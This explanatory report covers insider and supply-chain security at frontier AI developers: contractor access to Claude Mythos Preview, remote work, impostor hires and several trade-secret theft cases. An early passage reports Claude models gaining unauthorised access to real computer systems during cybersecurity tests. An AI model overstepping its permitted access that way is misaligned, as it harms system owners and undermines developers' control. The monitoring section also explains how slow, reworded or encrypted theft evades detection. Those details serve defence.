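In its February report, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

Firms that test models can also weaken a developer's security. Evaluators sometimes need a model without its usual safeguards to measure what it can do. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the models' internet access to a configuration mistake in an outside firm's test environment. The incidents show that a developer may depend on a contractor to keep a powerful model inside its test environment, although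 they did not involve theft of Anthropic's research.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. They had used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

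One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune's (2026) account of Bloomberg's report. The group reportedly used information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, to guess where to find the model. If so, one supplier's breach contributed to another. Mercor's own breach had been linked to a compromised software package, so the chain of events may have passed through three organisations before it reached Anthropic.

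Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The August *Risk Report* describes the incident mentioned earlier, in which contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an API key through a software flaw. Someone outside Anthropic alerted the company in April. The route had been open for several weeks by then, and for roughly two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

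The press reports and the *Risk Report* probably describe the same incident, since the model, the month, the length of access and the involvement of contractors all match. They differ on how access was gained. Bloomberg's sources emphasised a guess about the model's location, while Anthropic described a flaw and a key. Both could be correct, because a user would need a valid key and have to know which model to ask for.

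According to Anthropic, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks. The contractors could send prompts to the models and read the answers until Anthropic closed the route.

However, they could have kept the answers. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk of harm to be low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have sought help with biological weapons, but was much more concerned that someone might have used the answers for distillation. Someone with two weeks of access could collect a useful set of answers if nobody limited the number of requests. There is no public evidence that this happened.

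Anthropic responded quickly once it knew about the problem, but the final 90 minutes made up less than half a percent of the two weeks that Mythos Preview was exposed. Anthropic was slow to detect the access, and an outsider had to report it, even though the models were running on systems whose logs Anthropic could read.

A developer can reduce this risk by giving each contractor a separate key that works only for the assigned model and expires when the task ends. It can also cap the number of requests and check whether anyone starts using a key to call a different model. Someone who steals a key for a routine labelling task should then be unable to reach an unreleased model. But the servers have to enforce these restrictions correctly, and the contractors in this case had found a flaw in Anthropic's software.

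Better vetting would also help, but it takes time. If each background check took two hours, checking 50,000 workers would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year. A developer could instead reserve its most sensitive models for a smaller group of carefully vetted workers and give the rest older models, but it would then get less feedback on the new models, which are the ones it most needs to test and improve before release.

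## Working from home, and hiring people never met in person

Anthropic left the vetting of its data-labelling workers to outside firms and probably never met most of them. Developers see their own employees in person more often, as employees usually have to come to an office at least part of the time. How often depends on the company and the job.

### Office rules at the main developers

In a job advertisement online in January 2026, Anthropic said it expected all staff to spend at least 25 percent of their time in one of its offices, and more in some roles. Maxwell (2026) reported the same minimum in August in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*. Most of the company's staff live in the San Francisco Bay Area and come in regularly, while some who live further away come in for one week a month, according to the November 2026 version of its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

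OpenAI's office attendance requirements vary by job. Its *Research Program Manager* advertisement, online in November 2026, is for a post that works alongside the teams developing its main models and requires three days a week in the San Francisco office. Its *Senior Workplace Business Partner* advertisement, online in June, was for a post that helped run the offices and required five days. Two advertisements are a small sample, but they suggest that OpenAI sets attendance by what a job needs rather than by how much secret research the person will see.

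xAI appears to be stricter. Its engineers in Palo Alto usually worked from the office five days a week as of December 2025, according to xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*. Duke Capital Partners' *Human Resources Coordinator*, a copy of an xAI advertisement from August 2026, rules out both remote and hybrid work for that job.

Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* described a mixture of office and remote work in April 2025. Google, DeepMind's parent company, has expected most staff in the office about three days a week since 2022, and Meta introduced a similar rule in 2023. Actual attendance may be lower than these rules require.

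An office can also become unavailable. In August 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to stay at home for two days because its security contractor had warned that guards might strike, although the guards' union said it had not authorised or threatened one. Even developers that prefer office work therefore need secure remote access, unless they are willing to stop work on such days.

### What changes outside the office

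A home router is usually less well maintained than a company's network equipment, but work laptops normally encrypt their traffic, so an intruder who controls the router can see which services an employee contacts but not what the employee sends. The greater danger is that the intruder will attack other devices in the house, including a personal computer that the employee sometimes uses for work.

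Hackers also use other people's routers to hide their own location. In December 2023 the FBI removed malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had been using this way. A sign-in from a home internet address in San Francisco is therefore weak evidence that the employee is in San Francisco.

Working outside the office also changes who can see an employee's screen. An office visitor normally has to sign in at reception, but a developer doesn't know who lives with its employees or sits behind them on a train. A privacy filter is a sheet that darkens the screen when viewed from the side, so it helps against someone in the next seat but not someone directly behind. For trips abroad, a developer can lend employees a laptop with no research on it and wipe it when they return. This limits what border officials can copy, provided the employee doesn't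 sign in to all their usual accounts on arrival.

An employee working from home can confirm a strange request by video call, but this is a weaker check than it used to be. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the officer and several colleagues, and went on to make 15 transfers totalling about $25 million.

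The Arup fraud depended on the distance between two offices, and nothing suggests anyone had to be working from home. A developer can defend against similar tricks by having staff call back on a number from the company directory, or by requiring approval through a separate system the caller does not control.

### The LastPass engineer's home computer

In 2022, an intruder stole copies of customers' encrypted password vaults from LastPass, which makes software for storing passwords. The intruder first got into a software engineer's company laptop in August and took source code and technical documents. To read the company's cloud backups, the intruder also needed decryption keys that only four senior engineers could access.

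One of the four had an outdated media program, reportedly Plex, on a home computer. The intruder used a flaw in the program to install a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the master password to the engineer's LastPass vault. Plex had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the engineer had not installed the update.

The engineer's account also required a second sign-in check. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, the intruder got past it with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. The regulator also found that one master password opened both the engineer's personal vault and the work vault, which held the keys to the backups. It fined LastPass's British company £1.2 million in 2025.

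The intruder remained active until late October. LastPass said the intruder's activity was at first hard to distinguish from the engineer's because the credentials were valid. Alerts from Amazon's cloud service eventually revealed the problem.

LastPass had followed the usual advice to restrict its most important keys to a few people. That reduced the number of accounts useful to an intruder, but it also gave the intruder a short list of people to attack. The weakness was that one of them, an engineer, could open the company's secrets on a computer the company did not manage. Ordering the engineer back to the office would not have fixed this if the engineer could still open the work vault at home. If LastPass had accepted only managed devices, the engineer could have kept working from home, and the keylogger would probably have captured only personal passwords.

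### Photographs of TSMC's screens

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former engineers of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. One had left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines. Prosecutors alleged that he asked former colleagues for the information to help Tokyo Electron win more of TSMC's business. Tokyo Electron dismissed him and said it had found no evidence that the information had reached third parties. Prosecutors later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

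The TSMC employees reportedly opened confidential documents on company laptops while working remotely and photographed the screens with their phones. If so, they had permission to sign in and used approved devices, and no file left TSMC's systems. TSMC said it discovered the problem through routine monitoring, so the employees' use of the documents apparently left traces even though the photographs did not.

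A camera is a practical way to steal research but not model weights. If a screen shows 50 lines of code, the 50,000-line training pipeline from the earlier example fits into 1,000 photographs. At five seconds each, a thief could take them in under an hour and a half. If each screen could display 2,500 bytes of a 2-terabyte weights file as text, the thief would need 800 million photographs, which would take about 127 years without a break at the same rate.

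Remote work adds little to the risk of employees photographing their screens unless the office has stricter rules about cameras. A chip plant, for example, can ban camera phones and check people at the door. If an AI developer lets staff keep phones on their desks, an employee could take the same photographs at headquarters, although a colleague might notice someone taking a thousand of them.

### Which device controls stop which attacks

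Companies commonly use four controls for remote staff. They can accept sign-ins only from managed devices, require hardware sign-in keys, and check every request (an approach called "zero trust"). They can also provide remote desktops, which run in a data centre and send only a picture of the screen to the employee's own machine.

| Attack | Managed devices only | Hardware key | Checks on every request | Remote desktop |
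|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on a personal computer | Yes | No | Yes, if they include the device | Partly |
| Fake sign-in page | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Access token copied to a thief's computer | No, if the check happens only at sign-in | No | Yes, if they include the device | No |
| Theft of a locked laptop | Mostly | Partly | Yes, once the employee reports it | Yes, for work files |
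| Someone reading the screen | No | No | No | No |
| Phone camera | No | No | No | No |

Hardware keys have an unusually good record against fake sign-in pages. Google told Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. The figure is Google's own, and it covers only phishing. A key might not have helped at LastPass, because the intruder used a cookie to bypass the second check.

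Google was also an early user of zero trust. After Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009, it stopped trusting connections just because they came from inside the office. Its system, BeyondCorp, checks the user's identity, the condition of their device and what they have permission to open, whether they are at headquarters or at home. This removes much of the difference between home and office in the risk of attacks over the network, but it doesn't change who can see the employee's screen.

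The checks have to include proof of the device's identity, for example from a secret key locked inside one of its chips. A token copied to another computer then fails because the thief can't supply that proof. But if malware runs on the managed laptop itself, the proof is genuine and the request goes through.

A remote desktop keeps files off the employee's computer, and the company can turn off copying and pasting. Remote desktops work best on managed laptops. On an infected personal computer, malware could still record the screen and keystrokes, and perhaps type commands.

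Software on a laptop cannot reliably detect a phone pointed at the screen. Some companies display the viewer's name or a hidden code on the screen, which may help them trace a photograph that later becomes public. Retyping the text removes these marks, and a competitor who obtains the photograph has no reason to publish it. Limiting how much each person can open from home is more useful.

### Applicants with false identities

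All of these controls assume that the employee is the person the company thinks it hired. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed publicly to sell shares on Nasdaq. In the filing, as quoted by Constantin, Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to continue to be, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

In that sentence, Anthropic gives no number, names no country and doesn't say whether any of these people got a job. The cover of its *S-1/A-1*, the amended filing, carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the filing's accuracy. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But they can also be sued for false statements, so Anthropic's statement that it has already been a target deserves more weight than a warning about what might happen.

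The best-documented schemes are North Korean, and their main purpose is to earn money for the government. They usually work like this:

1. A programmer in North Korea, or working for it from China or Russia, applies for a remote job. Someone else may take the interview, or the programmer may use AI to alter their face or voice.
2. The applicant uses the identity of a real American, which an accomplice has stolen or rented. A background check then finds a genuine person with a clean record.
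3. The company sends a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there keeps it switched on and connected, often beside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm.
4. The programmer controls the laptop from abroad, so the company sees its own device connecting from an American home. The wages go through American accounts before most of the money reaches North Korea.

The managed device helps the impostor because the company supplied and approved it. A hardware key may not stop the impostor if an accomplice can plug it in and press the button.

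The US Department of Justice has described several large schemes. Its figures cover different periods and include both convictions and accusations:

| Case | American companies | Identities used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona, sentenced July 2025 | 309 | 68 | More than $17 million |
| Massachusetts indictment, June 2025 | More than 100 | More than 80 | At least $5 million |
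| Five guilty pleas announced November 2025 | More than 136 | More than 18 | More than $2.2 million |

Chapman ran a laptop farm in her home, where agents found more than 90 computers in October 2023. She had also sent 49 devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme brought in an average of about $55,000 per company. A research program manager at OpenAI would earn $239,000 to $328,000 a year, not counting any shares, so a frontier developer would be an attractive target even for someone interested only in the salary.

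Some of these workers also steal money or data. *Before you hire 'Dave from Plano'* (North Texas e-News, 2026) describes a Georgia case in which prosecutors charged four North Koreans with using false or stolen identities to get remote jobs and then stealing nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had copied employers' code repositories to personal accounts and demanded money not to publish them. The Massachusetts indictment is the most relevant to AI developers. Prosecutors allege that a conspirator abroad accessed a laptop belonging to a California defence contractor, which makes AI-powered equipment, and took export-controlled technical data.

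Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators have found, and estimates of the total are much less firm. According to North Texas e-News, *Fortune* reported that 47 percent of applications for remote IT jobs based in the United States showed warning signs associated with North Korean schemes, up from 11 percent in the third quarter of 2024. These signs do not prove that an applicant is an impostor. The North Texas e-News article is a media release featuring Matthew Rodgers, whose company sells background checks, though he cautioned employers against treating every remote developer as suspicious.

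Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, and a screening tool flags 90 percent of the impostors and 10 percent of the honest applicants. It flags 18 impostors and 98 honest people, so only about one in six of those flagged is an impostor. If the developer rejected everyone it flagged, it would lose many good candidates.

In 2024 KnowBe4, a security company that trains other companies' staff to recognise fraud, hired a software engineer who was using a stolen identity. The engineer had passed four video interviews and a background check, and the photograph was an AI-altered stock picture. The new laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 cut off the device the same day and said it had lost no data.

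A company may also notice from keystroke delays that the person typing is far from the laptop. Amazon became suspicious of a contractor's employee in 2025 partly because keystrokes from a laptop in Arizona took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive, several times longer than Amazon expected from someone in the United States. This method catches someone who controls the laptop from another continent, but not a local stand-in who does the typing.

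AI has made getting hired easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to prepare applications, pass coding tests and then do the jobs, in some cases without being able to program or write professional English on their own.

### Meeting candidates in person

A face-to-face meeting defeats the simplest version of these schemes, since a programmer in Pyongyang can't attend. xAI said in an undated job advertisement that it planned to hold final interviews in person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round of interviews to make sure candidates had mastered the fundamentals.

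Anthropic holds all its interviews over Google Meet, according to its careers page. That makes impersonation easier, but the rule on office attendance provides a later check, because someone who has to come in for a week each month will have to appear in person fairly soon. The check is more useful if the new employee has to appear before receiving any access, and if an interviewer confirms that it is the same person. The developer can hand over the laptop and hardware key at that meeting instead of posting them.

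An in-person meeting is weaker evidence of identity when the person checking doesn't know what the worker looks like. In the cases behind the November 2025 guilty pleas, two American accomplices took employers' drug tests in place of the overseas workers. The drug-testing laboratory presumably had no reason to know what the workers looked like.

Some accomplices don't need a false identity. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American citizen in Maryland, used his own name and showed his passport in a video interview. He got a software job on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration and let someone in China do the work. An in-person meeting before he was hired would have confirmed his identity, but regular office work would have made the arrangement much harder, because colleagues would have expected him to explain his code.

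States can also send someone to work or study in person for years. Sergey Cherkasov, whom Dutch intelligence identified as a Russian military intelligence officer, lived as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira. He completed a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University in Washington and won an internship at the International Criminal Court, but Dutch officials turned him back when he arrived to start it in 2022. He had genuine Brazilian papers under the false name, so an employer checking his passport would have found nothing wrong.

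An agent who applies under their real name has no false identity to discover, and may have a real degree, excellent references and the ability to do the job. Interviews and criminal-record checks are poor at detecting loyalty to a foreign government. A private company also can't investigate someone's finances, relatives and travel as thoroughly as a government does before granting access to secrets. Constantin relayed Anthropic's statement to the *Financial Times* that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring of insider risk. Access controls and monitoring would still matter if the vetting failed, or if someone put pressure on an honest employee after they joined.

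Strict checks also affect honest applicants. Frontier developers recruit many researchers from abroad, and Anthropic sponsors visas. Rejecting people because of their nationality would shrink the talent pool and could break American employment law, and a foreign government could still recruit an American citizen.

### Whether remote work leads to more breaches

The most frequently quoted figure comes from IBM's 2021 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Breaches in which remote work was a factor cost an average of $4.96 million, compared with $3.89 million for other breaches, a difference of $1.07 million. Organisations with more than half their staff working remotely also took 58 days longer to find and contain a breach.

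IBM sells security products, but the study's method is a more serious problem. The Ponemon Institute, which did the research, interviewed people only at organisations that had suffered a breach, 537 in all, so the study can't show whether remote work makes a breach more likely. The costs are estimates based on the interviews, and the participants judged whether remote work had contributed. Organisations with many remote staff may also be larger or hold more data, which would raise the cost wherever people worked.

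The expected yearly cost depends on both the chance of a breach and the cost of each one. Suppose an office-based company has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year. Its expected loss is $77,800 at IBM's lower figure. A remote company with a 1.5 percent chance would expect to lose slightly less, $74,400, even at the higher figure. IBM's study contains no evidence that remote companies have fewer breaches, but its cost figures would be the same if they did.

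The difference also seems to have shrunk. IBM's 2023 report associated a remote workforce with breach costs about $173,000 above average. IBM calculated that figure differently, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one, but companies had probably also become better at remote work since rushing into it in 2020.

Opinion surveys are even weaker evidence. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, asked about 200 managers in 2020 whether a remote worker had caused a breach since the pandemic began, and 20 percent said yes. It had no figure for office workers over the same months, and some of the breaches might have happened even if those workers had been in the office.

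Incident records don't show clearly whether working from home made organisations less secure. The FBI received 69 percent more complaints of internet crime in 2020 than in 2019, but many came from ordinary consumers. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit, counted 1,108 publicly reported data compromises in the United States in 2020, 19 percent fewer than the year before, although millions of people had started working from home. The number rose to 1,862 in 2021. Criminals' methods and companies' reporting habits were also changing, and some breaches come to light only months later.

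The evidence about particular weaknesses in remote access is better. Coalition, an insurer, reported in 2024 that customers who left a remote-desktop service directly open to the internet were 2.5 times as likely to make a claim as others. The figure is based on real claims, but companies that leave such a service open may also be careless in other ways. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined data collected by password-stealing malware. Among the infected computers that held company logins, 46 percent were unmanaged and contained both personal and work passwords. This resembles the LastPass case, and it supports restricting work to managed devices more clearly than restricting it to the office.

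No published study appears to have compared frontier AI developers with different office rules, and such a study would be hard to do well. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of a serious theft every year, they would suffer an average of 2.5 thefts in total over five years. If remote work doubled the risk, the average would be five, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, and some thefts might never be discovered.

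## Employees who take material, and what monitoring can catch

Managed laptops and identity checks do little against an employee who was honest about their identity and later decides to take material. Researchers have studied such employees mainly by collecting past cases and looking for shared features.

### What researchers have learned from past insiders

The best-known collection of insider incidents belongs to CERT, a cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) draws on more than 3,000 incidents and recommends 22 practices. The incidents include fraud and sabotage, so many of the people involved had little in common with an AI researcher.

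In a smaller but more relevant CERT study from 2011, Andrew Moore and colleagues examined 48 thefts of intellectual property and described two common patterns. An "entitled independent" acts alone and takes work they helped to produce because they feel it belongs to them. They often want it for a new job. An "ambitious leader" recruits others and takes more than their own work, often to start a business or to supply a foreign organisation.

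Eric Shaw and Harley Stock summarised research of this kind in a 2011 white paper for Symantec, which sold security software. About 75 percent of the thieves took material they had permission to use. About 65 percent had already accepted another job or started a competing company, and more than half stole within a month of leaving. Staff in non-technical jobs discovered most of the thefts.

Shaw and Laura Sellers tried to explain how people reach that point in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Their path has four stages before the harmful act:

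1. The person has a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or poor social skills.
2. They come under stress, for example from debt, divorce or a missed promotion.
3. They start to behave in ways that worry others, such as quarrelling with managers or ignoring security rules.
4. The organisation responds badly. It may ignore the behaviour, or it may humiliate or abruptly dismiss the person.

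Employers have the most direct control over the fourth stage. A manager who notices that a researcher is struggling can offer help or a change of duties before an investigation is needed. But Shaw and Sellers used the path to organise earlier case studies, and did not test it on a new sample. Most people who have debts and quarrel with their managers never steal anything, so the path is a poor way to predict who will.

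In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew ten lessons from a handful of disasters that they chose because security had failed. One was the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, where an Army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people. Investigators had seen his emails to an extremist preacher, and colleagues had heard his views, but nobody combined the two pieces of information. Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will recognise and report warning signs, or that serious insider threats occur only in other organisations.

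All of this research relies on detected cases. Suppose there are 100 thieves. Half copy many files just before they leave, and companies catch 60 percent of them. The other half photograph a few pages a week for years, and companies catch 6 percent. Researchers would then have 30 cases of the first kind and three of the second. They might conclude that 91 percent of thieves act just before leaving, when only half do. Companies also don't disclose some of the thefts they discover, because they want to protect their reputations.

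Many of the studies also lack a comparison group of honest employees. If most thieves had recently accepted another job, an employer has a reason to look more closely at that point, but nearly everyone who accepts another job is honest.

### Four cases by the same questions

The following cases all involve AI developers or chip companies. Only Ding's has produced a verdict.

| Person and company | Material | Route | Where the person was | How it came to light | Legal status |
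|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | More than 2,000 pages about AI data centres | Notes app, PDF files and a personal cloud account | California and China | News of his own company, then old network logs | Convicted by a jury in January 2026 |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Allegedly, files about xAI's models | Work laptop to personal storage | Unclear | Review of laptop logs | Civil lawsuit, filed August 2025 |
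| Samaneh Ghandali and two others, Google and other companies | Allegedly, hundreds of files, including some on chip security | Messaging platform, then photographs of screens | California, later Iran | Google's security systems | Criminal charges, February 2026 |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly, recordings of executives' meetings | Hidden recorder | OpenAI's office | Staff found the recorder | Criminal charge, October 2026 |

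### Linwei Ding and the borrowed badge

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains and runs its AI models. In March 2024 a grand jury charged him with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged that he had moved files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A trial jury convicted him on seven counts of each.

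His method needed no hacking:

1. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop.
2. He saved the notes as PDF files, which helped him to avoid immediate detection.
3. He uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account.

He did this for about a year from May 2022. According to the indictment, he spent around five months of that time in China, where he helped raise money for a startup that had offered to make him its chief technology officer. He then founded his own company.

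Google noticed another upload in early December 2023, while Ding was in China again. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. Google's security staff then checked the building's cameras and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the entrance on three days in December, which made it look as though Ding was at work in California. A search of older network records revealed the uploads from 2022, about 19 months after they began.

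Remote work was not necessary for the theft, because Ding could have made the same uploads from his desk in California. But it made his second career easier by letting him spend months in China without giving up his job. He also did not need any software that Google rented from another company, since the Notes app came with the laptop and the cloud account was on Google's own service.

The badge trick shows that office attendance is a weak security check, because a door reader records the badge and not the person carrying it. But if Ding's laptop had connected from China on a day when his badge opened a door in California, a program comparing the two records could have flagged the conflict that day.

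Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. He was convicted, but a developer that shares research widely may still find it harder to prove in court that the research was secret.

### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

Li was one of xAI's early engineers and helped develop its Grok models. xAI alleges that he sold about $7 million of company shares in the summer of 2025 and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says that on 25 July he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and that he resigned three days later.

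xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, when it reviewed records from its security software. By its account, Li admitted at a meeting three days later that he had taken files, and that he had tried to hide this by renaming them and deleting records. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the company's position while a case continues, and does not decide whether Li broke the law.

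xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself, though she allowed xAI to file a new version.

If the allegations are true, Li took material from a field he had worked in, days before leaving for a competitor, and closely resembles Moore's entitled independent. The alleged copying required only a work laptop that could send files to personal storage. Unless the company blocks such transfers, an employee can make them as easily in the office as at home.

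### Google chip files and Iran

In February 2026 federal prosecutors in California charged Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi worked at another company that designs chips for phones. The files at issue allegedly covered processor security and cryptography, so the case concerns chips more than AI, but the same method would work equally well for stealing AI research.

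Prosecutors say Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform, in channels named after the three defendants. Google's security systems detected her activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She allegedly signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information with outsiders.

The defendants then allegedly began photographing screens by hand. The night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work computer, showing his employer's trade secrets. Prosecutors say a device linked to her opened the photographs in Iran. They have charged the three with theft and obstruction, but not with spying for the Iranian government.

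The defendants chose the outside software platform used in the alleged theft, so Google could not have prevented its use by changing its own suppliers. It could only have blocked the platform on work computers. Remote work may have mattered for the last step. Khosravi apparently had his work computer with him the night before a trip, when his wife allegedly photographed it. If she had done this at the office, someone might have noticed.

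### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had concealed it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The device's contents were encrypted. Compton and Casiano (2026) reported in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* that the company used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities.

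Prosecutors say cameras had recorded Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. On 5 October he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found a similar recorder, along with his wallet and identity card. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates the planting to 5 October, but the Justice Department says staff had found the first recorder five days earlier.

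Alfozan's preparations allegedly left records in ordinary work tools. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and where its executives sat. AsiaOne adds that he used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A chatbot account linked to his wife also received questions about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card.

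The FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his family on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the ticket was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

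It is much less clear whether he was spying for anyone. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first held him without bail as a flight risk. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineter granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete.

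The next day prosecutors asked for the bond to be revoked. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) says they claimed investigators had found dozens of recordings, many of which might contain trade secrets, and AI-written transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. A device that was in one room for two days would probably not have produced that many recordings, so the recording may have started earlier. Prosecutors also quoted a May message in which the royal told him that "Saudi needs you more" than the US did. AsiaOne reports that the royal was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The messages could mean that he was planning a career move or that he was working for a foreign state, and the charge covers only the recording.

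The alleged method required him to be in the building, so remote work could not have made it easier. The recorder did not require outside software either. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors separately allege he uploaded files to Dropbox, a commercial storage service, and photographed confidential files. Those methods resemble the ones in the other three cases.

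DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls might have limited what Alfozan could learn about executives' travel, but a locked door and regular searches of the room would have been more useful against the recorder.

### How monitoring software works

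Behaviour analytics software compares an employee's activity with what is normal for that person and for others in similar jobs. Suppose an engineer opens an average of 40 internal documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 10. If the engineer opens 100 one day, the software might raise an alert, because that is six standard deviations above average. It would do the same if the engineer had just joined a new project and was reading its history.

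A patient thief can avoid this kind of alert. Five extra documents a day is only half a standard deviation above the engineer's average, but it adds up to 1,250 documents over 250 working days. If the theft began before the program measured the engineer's normal activity, the average already includes the extra documents. AI agents make detection harder, because an engineer may now have a legitimate reason for an agent to open thousands of files in an afternoon.

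Data-loss prevention software examines the material instead of the person. It runs on laptops, in email systems and at the edge of the company's network. It checks whether an outgoing file has a confidential label or matches a stored fingerprint of a protected document. If so, it can block the transfer or alert an investigator. To make fingerprints, the software typically breaks a document into short overlapping passages and stores a code for each, so it can recognise a copied paragraph inside a different file.

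Fingerprint matching works best against careless copying. If a thief retypes a passage or asks an AI model to reword it, the fingerprints will no longer match. Encrypting or compressing a file hides its contents from a program that monitors only network traffic, although software on the laptop may detect the compression. Neither the network program nor the laptop software would have detected a recorder plugged into a television.

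A decoy document is a realistic file that nobody needs for their work, such as a false description of a future model's training method, so any attempt to open it is suspicious. Rippling's empty Slack channel was a similar decoy. The developer has to exclude its search programs and AI assistants from the alerts, since they may open every file they can find. It also has to keep honest researchers from finding the false method and wasting time testing it.

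### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one of a developer's 3,000 employees is stealing research, and a monitoring program checks everyone once a month. Each month, the program has a 90 percent chance of flagging the thief and a 1 percent chance of flagging each honest employee.

Each month the monitoring system flags about 30 of the 2,999 honest employees and an average of 0.9 thieves. Any one alert therefore has about a 3 percent chance of being right (0.9 divided by 30.9). Over a year, investigators would receive about 360 false alerts. If the false alerts fall at random among honest employees, around 340 of them would come under suspicion at least once.

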